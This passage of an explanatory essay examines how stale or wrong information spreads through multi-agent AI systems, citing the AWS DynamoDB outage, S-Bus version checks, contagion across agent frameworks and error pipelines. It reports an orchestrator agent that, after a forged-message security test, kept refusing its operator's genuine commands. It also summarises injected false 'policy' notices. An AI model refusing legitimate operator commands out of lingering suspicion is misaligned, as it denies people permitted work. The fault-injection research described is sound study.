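A schema catches missing or malformed values but not a wrong value in the right format. A required date helps a receiver judge how old a figure is, but can't show whether the figure changed after the sender sent it. *Maat* (2026), a design for automatic checks at handoffs, matches required fields to MAST's category of withheld information, though it presents the match as conceptual. Required fields can only prompt an agent for information the designer knew it would need to share.

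Experiments with structured handoffs have had mixed results. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) compared several kinds of summary with a typed schema with separate fields for facts and for restrictions on their use. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Signed but Not Safe* that the schema did not reliably outperform free text. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) also reports that restrictions could weaken when an agent shortened a message but kept its schema, so an agent can fill in every field and still turn a prohibition into a caution.

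Strict formats can cause failures of their own. In *MASLab* (2025), format errors accounted for 57 per cent of one framework's failures on a mathematics test and 22 per cent on a science test. Both tests used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and newer models probably follow formats better.

Chen and colleagues tried a more demanding structure. For each requirement in a user's request, the orchestrator had to supply an exact quotation and a rule that a program could evaluate. The program discarded any requirement whose quotation didn't appear in the request, then checked the agents' final decision against the rules. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the program caught 78.7 per cent of the decisions that broke a requirement, compared with 59 per cent for a language model checking the same runs. Many of those runs involved deliberate tampering, so the rates for accidental errors may differ.

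The remaining violations occurred because the orchestrator had extracted requirements wrongly or left them out. When the researchers supplied a perfect list of requirements, there were no violations. In runs of two other models without tampering, the new method allowed slightly more violations than an ordinary structured message, though the researchers did not test the difference for statistical significance.

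Another approach is to record whose belief a claim is. *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. In it, Bob tells Alice that he has found an apple in the bedroom, and Alice notes that Bob believes the apple is there. Agent 1 could have recorded the walls in the same way, as Agent 2's belief, which would have left room for doubt but not shown where the mistake was. The full system completed tasks 4 to 28 per cent more efficiently than the best alternative, but it also changed how agents planned and when they sent messages, so the notation may account for little of the gain.

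For the street map, a quotation would have been more useful. Agent 2 could have copied row 3 of its grid into the message next to its claim about a wall at (3,1) or (1,3), and a program could have checked the claim against the row. Agent 2 could also have sent the whole grid, row by row, without coordinates.

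## A plan that was out of date: the Amazon outage of October 2025 and stale state among AI agents

Even if Agent 2 had copied its grid perfectly, the copy would have been accurate only until the streets changed. Agents often tell each other about things that change, such as stock levels, files and other agents' plans, so a correct claim can go stale before anyone acts on it.

Late on 19 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, made one of its main databases unreachable in Northern Virginia. The effects lasted into the following afternoon. The outage is unusually well documented, and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to a few ordinary programs, none of them AI, that passed plans to one another.

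### How an old plan replaced a new one

Customers' software finds the database, DynamoDB, by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. The directory returns the numerical addresses of load balancers, which spread requests across many servers. AWS often adds and removes load balancers, so it automated updates to the directory. One program, the DNS Planner, monitors the load balancers and regularly issues a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each of the database's names and the share of traffic each load balancer should get. Three copies of a second program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. The copies run independently in separate groups of data centres, so that the others can carry on if one fails.

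Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the names one at a time, and if another Enactor is updating the same name, it retries until it succeeds. This is normally quick. On 19 October, one Enactor had to retry several names and fell far behind, while the Planner kept issuing new plans. The plan numbers below are invented, but the order of events follows AWS's account.

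| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | DynamoDB's main record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than the last one applied, then falls behind | | Plan 99 |
| 2 | Still retrying other names | Applies plan 140 to every name | Plan 140 |
| 3 | Applies plan 100 | Starts deleting old plans | Plan 100 |
| 4 | | Deletes plan 100 | Empty |

The clean-up deletes plans that are many generations older than the one the Enactor has just applied. Plan 100 was that old, but it was also in use, so deleting it removed every address for the database's main name. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They identified the DNS problem after 50 minutes and restored the records after a little over two and a half hours.

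Wrong information then spread to other systems. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an internal account system whenever that system failed to respond. During the outage the account system responded with invalid answers, so the site did not bypass it and locked out legitimate customers.

### True when checked, false when used

The slow Enactor's check was correct when made, but a much newer plan was in place by the time the Enactor wrote plan 100 to the main record, and the design did not require a second check. AWS calls this a race condition, meaning that the outcome depends on the timing of two programs. Programmers call this kind a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. There was always a gap between the check and the write, and the delay made it long enough for a newer plan to be put in place. The clean-up had a similar weakness, since it relied on a plan's age alone to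 determine that the plan was no longer in use.

The standard remedy is to check the version and write the new plan in a single operation that no other program can interrupt. The slow Enactor would then have sent a request to write plan 100 only if the record held an older plan, and the request would have failed because the record held plan 140. Repeating the original check just before writing would have shortened the gap between the check and the write, but the fast Enactor could still have written during that gap.

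AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the race condition before restarting them, though its summary doesn't specify how. Every component had worked as designed, but none had the job of confirming that the plan in use was the right one. Responsibility for the outage was still clear, because one company had built all of the components. It could be harder to assign if the same fault occurred among agents that belong to different principals.

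### Old messages in a matching puzzle

A long delay between reading information and acting on it was unusual for an Enactor but is normal for a language model, which may spend minutes on a task. *Position* (2026), which calls for better control of shared data in multi-agent systems, gives the example of a programming agent that reads a file of shared functions and then spends a long time writing a second file that depends on it. Another agent may change the first file in the meantime. The paper argues that many failures of multi-agent systems are of this kind, and cites the 36.9 per cent of failures that MAST attributes to misalignment between agents. That figure is too broad to support the claim, because it includes agents that failed to ask for clarification, which can happen when nothing has changed.

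*AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a clearer case. The study tested networks of agents on coordination puzzles. In one puzzle, the agents had to form pairs with their neighbours, and a solution was valid only if no two neighbours were both left without a partner. In each round, all the agents wrote to their neighbours at the same time, so each message arrived one round after its sender had decided what to write.

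In a run with eight copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, two agents named Kyle and Dorothy were neighbours. In the second round, Kyle told Dorothy that it had just agreed to pair up with Timothy, and Dorothy told Kyle that it would try another neighbour. Neither plan worked, but the two agents never wrote to each other again. At the end, both answered that they had found no partner, although they could have paired with each other.

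Both messages were honest when sent, and both agents still relied on them in their final reasoning. Kyle listed Dorothy among the neighbours who had paired up or were pursuing other options, and Dorothy listed Kyle as taken. Each had seen its own plans fall through since the second round, but neither considered that the other's might have too. Puzzles of this size allowed five rounds of messages, so either agent had time to ask. A timestamp would probably not have helped, because the chat history already showed how old the messages were. A shared list of current pairs would have given them something to check, and so would a rule that agents must tell their neighbours when an arrangement falls through.

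This was one run, and Grötschla and colleagues don't report how often outdated messages caused a failure. They do list agents' readiness to accept neighbours' information among their general findings. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 per cent of the matching puzzles, the best result of the ten models tested, all of which are now more than a year old.

Some agents did notice the delay. In another puzzle, neighbours had to join different groups, and an agent called Samuel moved to Group 3 because too many agents had proposed Group 2. It then found that five others were also proposing Group 3. "Message lag is confusing," it wrote to one of them, Tyler. Tyler replied that their messages had crossed.

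### Copies of a task that drifted apart

Messages between agents can go stale even faster when they contain the work itself. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a home-automation system in daily use, run by three agents. (IoT, the "internet of things", means networked devices.) Rupert, the orchestrator, used Claude Opus 4.6 on a desktop computer, Percy used Gemini 3.1 Pro on a phone, and Jeeves used GPT-5.2 on a small computer connected to the lights, switches and sensors. They communicated through MQTT, a messaging protocol common among networked devices.

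The agents had no shared folder, so they pasted full task descriptions into their messages. Each recipient then had its own copy, which it could change without the others noticing, and the copies diverged within minutes. One agent took part in an experiment over MQTT, but another session of the same agent, which talked to people on Telegram, had no information about the experiment.

A more reliable network would not have prevented this. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out that a message can arrive intact and readable but contain stale information, so software that depends on that information has to check whether it is still valid.

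As a remedy, the researchers kept the shared information in Git, a system programmers use to track changes to files. Git gives each saved state, or commit, its own identifier. An agent can refer to a file in the shared record instead of pasting a copy, and can name the commit its work is based on. If the latest commit has a different identifier, the record has changed since then. Git also reports a conflict when two agents have made incompatible edits to the same file. The researchers later added an agent called Dewey to maintain the record. Dewey worked from a copy of the message traffic and could not operate the devices.

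Zhan and colleagues did not measure how well this worked, and it probably has some weaknesses. A new commit shows that something changed, but not whether the change matters to the plan. A plan for the lights could look outdated because Dewey had recorded something about a camera. Comparing versions of the relevant file would be more precise. The record can also fall behind events. The phone was out of contact for 35.7 seconds when the researchers cut its Wi-Fi, and during such a gap Dewey could not have learned what Percy was doing.

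The system later had the opposite problem, when an agent rejected valid messages. To test security, the researchers had sent forged messages over MQTT. Rupert then began to treat all MQTT traffic as suspect and refused genuine commands from its operator until a human confirmed them over Telegram. Its suspicion had some basis, because the message server did accept messages with a false sender's name. But Rupert kept acting on what it had learned during the test after the test was over. Nobody could correct this over MQTT, and a version number would not have helped, because Rupert no longer trusted anything that arrived there.

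### Checking everything an agent has read

Programmers have two main ways to stop one program from acting on data that another is changing. One is to lock the data, so that only one program can work on it at a time. Locking is slow when each program is an agent that has to wait for a language model. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) found that 16 agents took 99 seconds to finish a set of tasks when they worked in turn and less than 6 seconds when they worked in parallel.

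The alternative is optimistic concurrency control, which lets all the agents work at once and checks for conflicts only when an agent tries to save its results. If something the agent read has since changed, the system rejects the results, and the agent has to read the data again and redo its work.

S-Bus is a server that does this for agents. It stores their shared text in named records, and each record has a version number that rises by one with every change. Whenever an agent fetches a record, the server logs the record's name and version. Suppose the agent then submits new text for record k, having worked from version v_k. The server accepts the text only if

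current(k) = v_k, and current(j) = v_j for every other record j in the agent's log,

where current(j) is the latest version number of record j. The server blocks all other changes while it compares the numbers and saves the text, so nothing can change between the check and the write. This takes very little time, and the agent holds no lock while it is working.

The oat milk order shows how this works with two agents. Take the version of the story with the van, in which the menus called for 300 litres, and suppose that the ordering agent reads the stock record itself:

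| Time | What happens | Stock record | Order record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.50 | The ordering agent fetches both records, and the server logs stock 3 and order 7 | Version 3: 340 litres | Version 7: no oat milk |
| 12.00 | The stock agent records the van's 200 litres | Version 4: 140 litres | Version 7: no oat milk |
| 12.02 | The ordering agent submits an order without oat milk, and the server rejects it because the stock record is now at version 4 | Version 4: 140 litres | Version 7: no oat milk |
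| 12.04 | The ordering agent fetches both records again and submits an order for 160 litres, which the server accepts | Version 4: 140 litres | Version 8: 160 litres |

At 12.02 the order record was still at version 7, so a check on that record alone would have passed. The version check in the web's standard protocol has this limitation because it covers only the record that a program is about to change. S-Bus also checks the other records that the agent has read. In Khan's example, one agent switches a project to a different type of database while two others are writing a script and a set of tests for the old one. Without the wider check, the server would save the script and the tests without an error, even though they were written for the wrong database.

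Khan tested S-Bus with four agents that designed a data-processing system together. Each agent wrote one of the system's four parts and read all of them. With the check switched off, 590 of 639 saved changes relied on an outdated version of another part. With the check on, none of the 638 saved changes did, and the agents redid about 15 rejected changes in each run.

These numbers show that the server works as Khan designed it, but not that the agents produced better designs. The first number is high because four agents kept writing at the same time, and the second is zero because the server rejects exactly the changes that Khan was counting. In a separate test with 600 runs, GPT-4o-mini judged the results coherent every time, whether the check was on or off. Because every run passed, the test couldn't reveal a benefit, and it remains unclear whether version checks improve the work.

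Two established databases, PostgreSQL and Redis, also prevented every stale write when Khan adapted them for the purpose. The main advantage of S-Bus is that agents don't have to declare what they have read.

### Old text that the server cannot see

The server logs what it has sent to an agent, which may differ from what the agent uses. In the original story, the ordering agent relied on the coordinating agent's brief and never fetched the stock record, so S-Bus would have had no log entry for the stock and would have accepted the order. The server would also have no log entry for information an agent took from old notes in its memory file or from a task description pasted into a message.

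It is hard to say how much S-Bus misses. When agents in one of Khan's tests referred to a shared record, they had fetched it in the same step only 26 per cent of the time. *CoAgent* (2026), which proposes a rival system, cites the other 74 per cent as reads that are invisible to S-Bus. That may overstate the gap, since the log also keeps records that an agent fetched in earlier steps. With those included, the log contained 99.8 per cent of the records that agents reported using. But a human reviewer found that about half of a sample of these reports were overclaims, and Khan accepts that the true coverage is below 70 per cent.

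Fetching a record again doesn't solve the problem by itself. Khan tried a program that looked for mentions of a record in an agent's output and automatically fetched the latest version. This updated the log, which let the agent's work through even though the agent had written it from the old version. The results were as corrupted as they were without any check.

An agent that does reread a record has both the old and new text in its context. *STALE* (2026), a test of whether assistants can tell that their memories are out of date, found that models may recognise an outdated memory and still not apply the newer information, and that they are easily misled by questions that presuppose the old information. *CoAgent* tracks the information that has reached each agent and notifies the agent when that information changes. Such a notice could have helped Kyle and Dorothy if they had acted on it.

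Verification takes time too, so a correction may itself be stale when it arrives. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) represents an agent's belief as a number and studies what happens when a verifier corrects it late. Leaving out the influence of other agents, the model reduces to

e_(t+1) = e_t − c · e_(t−d)

where e_t is the error in round t, c is the strength of the correction and d is the delay in rounds. Suppose an agent overestimates the stock by 100 litres and the verifier corrects the whole error it observed (c = 1). Without a delay, the error is gone after one round. With a delay of one round, the error goes to 0, but the next correction is still based on the original 100 litres and pushes it to −100. After that it swings between 100 too few and 100 too many without ever settling. A weaker correction would die down eventually. This assumes that the verifier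 adjusts the belief by an amount. A verifier that simply reported the current stock would not cause the same swings, although its figure could still go stale.

### When fresh information made things worse

In one experiment, the agents' shared record was judged corrupted less often when one agent worked from outdated text, although Khan had expected such text to spoil the agents' work. Four agents worked on a programming problem and wrote to a shared record. In half of about 1,000 runs, one of them stopped fetching the record after the fifth step and worked from a copy made at the start. It still submitted its changes with the current version number, so S-Bus accepted them. GPT-4o-mini judged the final record corrupted in 29.1 per cent of the runs with a stale agent and 40.6 per cent of those in which every agent had fresh information. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference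 is 5.7 to 17.4 percentage points.

According to Khan, agents with the same up-to-date text all saw the same next step and wrote overlapping fixes for it. The stale agent was still working from the original problem, so it contributed something different. Samuel and the five agents that all proposed Group 3 had converged in a similar way.

The explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, the benefit came from dividing up the work, and a coordinator could get the same benefit by giving each agent a different step and keeping them all up to date. The result also varied by task, with the stale agent associated with less corruption in 10 of the 20 tasks and more in 6. Nobody compared the model's judgements with those of human experts.

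The version check itself did not help in another experiment, where four agents shared one record. They worked on investment portfolios, patient records and software designs, and GPT-4o-mini found contradictions in all 90 runs with the check, compared with 77 of 90 without it. Agents whose edits were rejected by the check tried again, so more contributions survived to contradict one another than when agents could overwrite each other's work. One agent might set the share of equities in a portfolio to 65 per cent, for example, and the next might set it to 60. Khan therefore recommends S-Bus for teams in which each agent writes to its own record, and says that agents should take turns when they edit the same one.

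## One outdated notice planted in six agent frameworks

Version checks work on stored records, but an outdated fact can also reach an agent as a plain sentence in its instructions, with no version number to compare. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team a plausible but outdated notice about a data-source migration (moving the team's data to a new location) and counted how many agents adopted it. They did this in six frameworks, the software packages developers use to connect agents. In five of the six, every agent adopted the notice.

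### Three layouts

The frameworks differ mainly in which agents read which outputs. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next, for example from a product manager to an architect to an engineer to a reviewer. In a star, a central agent (the hub) gives tasks to workers and collects their results. In a mesh, all the agents read one shared conversation.

Xie and colleagues put the notice into the system instructions of the entry agent, where the team's work begins.

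| Framework | Layout | Agents | Average share that adopted the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

The layouts differed more in how fast the notice spread than in the final result. In the chains, the share of agents with the notice rose one step at a time. In the stars, it jumped as soon as the hub adopted the notice, because the hub briefs all the workers. In the meshes, the notice spread almost at once.

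LangChain's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 22.1 percentage points. A LangChain agent reads only what the agent before it produced, so if one agent leaves out the notice, no later agent sees it. If the notice had a 92 per cent chance of being passed on at each handoff, the average would be 89 per cent and the standard deviation about 23 points, close to the reported figures. At that rate, the notice would reach the last agent in a chain of ten only about half the time. In MetaGPT, later agents also read documents from several earlier stages, which gives them more than one chance to pick up an error and may explain why every agent was affected.

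Several of the teams that reached 100 per cent included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, and the teams' layouts suggest why this didn't stop the notice. In CrewAI, the reviewer followed the manager's instructions and did not read the other workers' messages directly. In AutoGen and CAMEL, the reviewer could read the whole conversation, but the conversation already contained the notice. A reviewer could have caught the mistake by checking the data source, but nothing about its position in the team would have prompted it to.

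### What the percentages measure

The entry agent had little reason to doubt a notice in its own instructions, which have the developer's authority. The experiment therefore shows how far an error spreads once an agent has accepted it, but little about how often agents accept errors. In separate experiments with deliberate attacks, a plainly worded false claim in an ordinary message rarely reached the final result, whereas one presented as company policy or an urgent security fix usually did. This suggests that the notice might have spread less if a worker had merely mentioned it. An honest mistake can also be either a plain claim, such as a researcher's wrong figure, or an instruction, such as an error in an orchestrator's brief to its workers.

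The counting rule was also fairly broad. Xie and colleagues excluded agents that rejected or contradicted the notice, but they counted any agent that passed it on in its output or a shared document. An engineer that copied the notice into a summary and never used it would count. They also acknowledge that a yes-or-no measure may miss an agent that half accepts a wrong premise or quietly relaxes a requirement because of it.

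### An error at the hub and an error at the edge

Xie and colleagues gave the same notice to either the hub or a worker in the two star frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI. The notice reached every agent when it started at the hub. When it started at a worker, it reached an average of 9.7 per cent of agents in LangGraph and 15.9 per cent in CrewAI.

They argue that a worker's error spreads only if the hub adopts it, because workers communicate through the hub. In a star, a careful hub can therefore protect the workers from each other's errors, but no other agent checks the hub's own mistakes before they reach the workers.

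However, the low figures may overstate how well the hub filtered errors. In a team of four, the worker given the notice makes up 25 per cent of the agents. Averages of 9.7 and 15.9 per cent therefore mean that this worker often failed to adopt the notice, or that the count left it out. LangGraph's supervisor also chooses which worker acts next, so the worker with the notice may never have had a turn. If the worker didn't pass the notice on, some of the protection came from that rather than from the supervisor rejecting the error.

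A hub also needs some basis for rejecting a claim. The coordinating agent in the oat milk example was a hub, and it accepted the stock agent's figure because it had no other. An error by a worker at the edge is probably more dangerous when that worker is the team's only source on the subject.

### A model of adoption

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model that resembles those used for infectious diseases. It gives each agent i a number s_i(t) between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the agent holds the error in round t. The model uses three other quantities:

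- a_ij is the strength of the link from agent j to agent i. In the simplest case, it is 1 if i reads j's output and 0 if it doesn't.
- β is the probability that an agent adopts the error from one message that contains it.
- δ is the probability that an agent which holds the error drops it in a given round.

Agent i picks up the error from agent j when j holds the error, i reads j's output, and i accepts what it reads. The probability of all three is β · a_ij · s_j(t), so the probability that j does not pass on the error is 1 − β · a_ij · s_j(t). Multiplying this second probability across all the agents that i reads gives the chance that none of them passes on the error, and 1 minus that product is the chance that at least one does.

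This matters only if agent i does not already hold the error, which has probability 1 − s_i(t). If it does hold the error, it keeps it with probability 1 − δ. Adding the two cases gives the update rule, in which Π_j means "multiply over every agent j that i reads":

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − Π_j (1 − β · a_ij · s_j(t))]

If a worker reads only a hub, and the hub holds the error throughout, the expression in square brackets equals β. The table shows the probability that the worker holds the error, first with a high β and no correction, then with half that β and some correction.

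| Round | β = 0.67, δ = 0 | β = 0.335, δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Long run | 1.00 | 0.53 |

In the first case, the worker has a 0.33 probability of avoiding the error in each round, so its chance of avoiding it for three rounds is 0.33³, or about 0.04. In the second, the probability that the worker holds the error stops rising when the chance of picking it up in a round equals the chance of dropping it, at β / (β + δ) = 0.335 / 0.635, or about 0.53. Even when the worker is half as likely to adopt the error and has a 30 per cent chance of correction in every round, it is wrong more than half the time, because the hub keeps repeating the error.

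To calibrate the model, Xie and colleagues tracked a random codeword unrelated to the task and counted an agent as "infected" once its output contained the word. This separates the effect of the layout from that of the claim's content, but it measures only copying, because agents have no reason to dispute a meaningless word or correct it later. The resulting estimates of β and δ may be quite wrong for a claim that an agent could test.

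### When a small error grows

The update rule also gives a condition for whether a small error grows. When every s_i is close to 0, the factor 1 − s_i(t) is close to 1, and the chance of hearing the error from two agents at once is negligible. The expression in square brackets then reduces to a sum, where Σ_j means "add over every agent j":

s_i(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + β · Σ_j a_ij · s_j(t)

The links a_ij form a matrix, A, with a row for each receiving agent and a column for each sender. If errors can circulate through the links, the pattern of error across the team settles down after a few rounds, and from then on each application of A multiplies it by the same factor. Mathematicians call this factor the spectral radius, ρ(A). Each round therefore multiplies the error by 1 − δ + βρ(A), which is greater than 1 when

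βρ(A) > δ

Spread then outpaces correction. Assume that all links have strength 1 and take the second pair of values from the example, β = 0.335 and δ = 0.3:

| Layout | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Greater than δ = 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and three workers, links both ways | 1.73 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Three agents that all read one another | 2 | 0.67 | Yes |
| One-way chain of four agents | 0 | 0 | No |

The spectral radius, ρ(A), of 0 is a problem because errors do travel down one-way chains. According to Xie and colleagues' appendix, LangChain's workflow has no link from a later role back to an earlier one. MetaGPT's agents read more of the earlier work, but its stages also run in one order. The matrix of links therefore has a spectral radius of 0 for both frameworks, yet the notice reached 89.2 per cent of the agents in one and all of them in the other. If the links in a chain of four ran both ways,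 ρ(A) would be 1.62, but the architect would then have to read the engineer's output, which it doesn't do in LangChain.

The condition is mathematically correct, but it only determines whether an error can sustain itself by circulating. In a star, the hub may drop an error and pick it up again from a worker's report. In a one-way chain, an error can't return to an agent that has dropped it, so it eventually dies out if its source disappears and δ is above zero. However, a team of four that finishes its work in one pass may be done before then.

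The source of the error may also never disappear, because the notice was in the entry agent's instructions, which presumably stayed the same throughout a run. In the model, with β = 0.335 and δ = 0.3, if the entry agent always holds the error, the next three agents in the chain hold it with probabilities of 0.53, 0.37 and 0.29. The last agent is still wrong in more than a quarter of cases, even though the condition is not met.

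In a mesh of three agents with the same parameter values, the error can persist after the original mistake is gone. If the agents still hold the claim at that point, each continues to hold it about half the time, because they keep repeating it to one another. A slightly higher β would produce false consensus, in which most agents in a system hold the same wrong claim and go on holding it.

Even above the threshold, an error in a small team may die out before it spreads. If one agent in the mesh of three starts with an error, there is a 30 per cent chance that it drops the error in the first round and a 44 per cent chance that neither of the others picks it up in that round. The error would therefore vanish in the first round in about 13 per cent of runs. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) notes that an agent can go along with a peer that is wrong or keep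 an unsupported premise in later rounds, and an error survives the first round only if at least one of these happens.

A star's spectral radius is also the same whether an error starts at the hub or at a worker, although the starting point made a large difference in the experiment. Xie and colleagues therefore add a second measure, the principal eigenvector of A, which ranks agents by how much an error starting at each would contribute to early growth. It correctly ranks the hub first. With equal links, however, the hub's score is only 1.73 times a worker's, while the measured spread from the hub was 10.3 times as great as from a worker in LangGraph and 6.3 times in CrewAI. The model could match those ratios if the hub gave workers' messages very little weight, but someone would have to measure that weight.

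*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) takes that approach. It measures how individual agents respond to errors in their input and combines those responses along the route that messages actually took. Its predictions depend on the layout, where the error enters, and which agent's output counts as the result. The last two matter a great deal in a chain, where an error that begins with the last agent can reach no other agent but still spoils the final answer.

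The six frameworks could not test the condition well in any case, because a test needs some teams above the threshold and others below it, and the notice reached nearly every agent in all six. Xie and colleagues call the risk indicator based on the condition a heuristic and "not a deployment guarantee or calibrated risk predictor". It could help a developer compare two designs with loops, or see why cutting a link back to the hub might let an error fade, but it can't show that a pipeline is safe.

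### When several messages come from one mistake

The model treats each message as a separate chance to persuade the agent, which would be reasonable if the agent judged each message afresh. With β = 0.335, an agent that reads the same error from three colleagues adopts it with probability 1 − 0.665³, or about 71 per cent. But if all three colleagues got the error from one notice, their messages contain no more evidence than a single message, and an agent that recognised this would adopt the error 34 per cent of the time.

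Agents may also err in the opposite direction. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that repetition provides social reinforcement, as when people take up a behaviour only after seeing several others do it. The third message would then be more persuasive than the first, and the true figure would be higher than 71 per cent. A single message might have almost no effect in such a team, so estimating β from pairs of agents would make larger groups look safer than they are.

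The assumption also affects the model's predictions for long conversations. If δ is zero, the model predicts that a worker who keeps hearing an error will eventually adopt it, however small β is. That may fit an agent that is guessing, but an agent that has opened the database and found the notice out of date should reject it in the tenth round for the same reason as in the first. Because the model gives both agents the same β, it could greatly overestimate how likely the second is to adopt the error over a long conversation.

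In a mesh, two agents that have read the same conversation will also often both hold an error or both be free of it. Suppose each holds the error half the time and always passes it on. If they were independent, a third agent would receive the error from at least one of them 75 per cent of the time. If they always agreed, that would fall to 50 per cent. Agents that run on the same language model probably agree more often, because they tend to find the same claims plausible.

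### Layouts, models and tasks

Other experiments on layout seem at first to contradict how quickly the notice spread throughout the stars and meshes. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), cumulative error rose steadily with each step in a chain but stayed flatter in a star and a mesh. The star also reduced disagreement between agents fastest in the early steps. According to Meiklejohn's summary of MAS-FIRE, a study that planted 15 types of fault in multi-agent systems, linear pipelines were extremely vulnerable, while designs that revisit their work were resilient, at 79 to 91 per cent.

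These results are compatible if links that carry errors also carry corrections. Xie and colleagues followed one claim that the agents seem to have had little occasion to test, so extra links only spread it faster. When at least one agent can recognise a mistake, extra links also give that agent more opportunities to tell the others. In a chain, errors spread more slowly, but agents have fewer chances to correct them. The model represents this trade-off poorly because δ has the same value whether or not any upstream agent can recognise the error.

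The language model matters too. According to Meiklejohn, GPT-5 scored only 6.3 per cent under a fault called "blind trust", compared with 70.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, because GPT-5 complied so strictly with what it received. A framework connects the agents but leaves the choice of model to the developer, so the percentages for LangGraph or CrewAI apply to a particular combination of software, model and instructions. Other models might pass on the same notice more or less readily in the same layout.

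The task may matter just as much. Xie and colleagues' later experiments used 20 tasks of each of three kinds: analysing income data from a remote file, solving competition-style mathematics problems with a calculator, and answering school science questions with the help of Wikipedia. Some errors are easy to notice in such tasks. An agent that tries to load a file from an old address may get an error message, but one that loads an old copy from the right address gets a plausible answer. We can infer little from either case about a team of 50 agents working for weeks, where the notice could spread by more routes but the agents would also have more chances to find evidence against it.

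### The cost of correcting late

Xie and colleagues also studied what happens when a correction comes late. In a software project, an architect who believes the notice designs the system around the wrong data source. The engineer writes code for that design, and the quality-assurance agent writes tests that the code passes. A correction that arrives after this contradicts not only the notice but also the design, the code and the tests, which all agree with one another. Xie and colleagues call this growing resistance to correction "consensus inertia".

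To measure it, they intervened at different steps and counted the "polluted rounds" so far, which show how much work was already based on the error.

| Step at which they intervened | Agent they targeted | Polluted rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Architect | 1.0 |
| 4 | Quality-assurance engineer | 2.9 |
| 6 | Architect | 3.9 |

Later corrections come after more error has accumulated, as they would in almost any team that kept working in the meantime. The count doesn't show whether the agents resisted the correction or how much work they had to redo. Two polluted rounds could mean one line in a plan that nobody used or the basis of the whole program. The target also changed from the architect to the quality-assurance engineer and back, so the three figures differ in more than timing. If anything, the growth in polluted rounds slowed, from 1.9 extra rounds between steps 2 and 4 to 1.0 between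 steps 4 and 6.

The model doesn't include inertia, because δ stays constant throughout a run. If errors do harden, δ should fall as documents accumulate, and an error that would have faded in the second round could become self-sustaining by the sixth. The AI Village's search for its mailing list offers some support, since the agents held on to the claim for days after humans had told them the truth. A direct test would give teams the same correction at different steps, always through the same agent, and count how many agents still relied on the notice at the end.

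## What happens to an error along a pipeline of agents

An error can also change form as agents build on it, and some forms are harder to check than others. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed wrong numbers through a pipeline of four agents. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned the results into a 300- to 500-word report, and a reviewer checked it. Only the researcher saw the filings.

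### From a number to a conclusion

Singh and Pawar illustrate the problem with Boeing's cost of goods sold, the direct cost of making what it sells. The true figure was $63.1 billion, but the researcher agent reports $71.2 billion. The error then passes through four states:

1. Raw fact: "$71.2 billion" is a single number that anyone with the filing can check.
2. Derived: the analyst calculates that costs rose by 8.3 per cent in a year. To check this, someone has to find the numbers behind it and redo the calculation.
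3. Narrative: the writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply-chain disruptions, so the report now gives a cause for the increase.
4. Invisible: the reviewer, which can only check whether the report is consistent with itself, approves the analysis.

To measure this, Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in the researcher agent's output, across 140 questions about real filings. Most were dollar amounts, which they raised or lowered by 15 to 40 per cent. They then looked for the errors at every stage, using GPT-4o to judge what seemed suspicious without seeing the filings, and an ordinary program to compare the numbers with the correct ones.

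| Output checked | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by the program | Caught by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The steepest drop came between the researcher and the analyst, where facts became calculations. The reviewer made little difference. By the end, 23.7 per cent of the errors had escaped both checks, and Singh and Pawar count all of these as survivors. Some may have disappeared because the writer left out the affected number, so the figure probably overstates the share of errors that remained undetected in the final reports.

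### Three probabilities and their product

In another experiment, all four agents were Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a similar program checked the text at each handoff. When it found a wrong number, it attached a correction for the next agent. Singh and Pawar took the probability of escape to be the share of planted errors that each check missed.

| Handoff | Change of state | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
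| Researcher to analyst | Raw fact to derived | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Analyst to writer | Derived to narrative | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Writer to reviewer | Narrative to invisible | 10.7% | 89.3% |

If the three checks worked independently, the probability of escaping all of them would be

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

or about 10.6 per cent. This describes a pipeline with a check at every handoff. Without any checks, 60.7 per cent of the planted errors were still in the final report.

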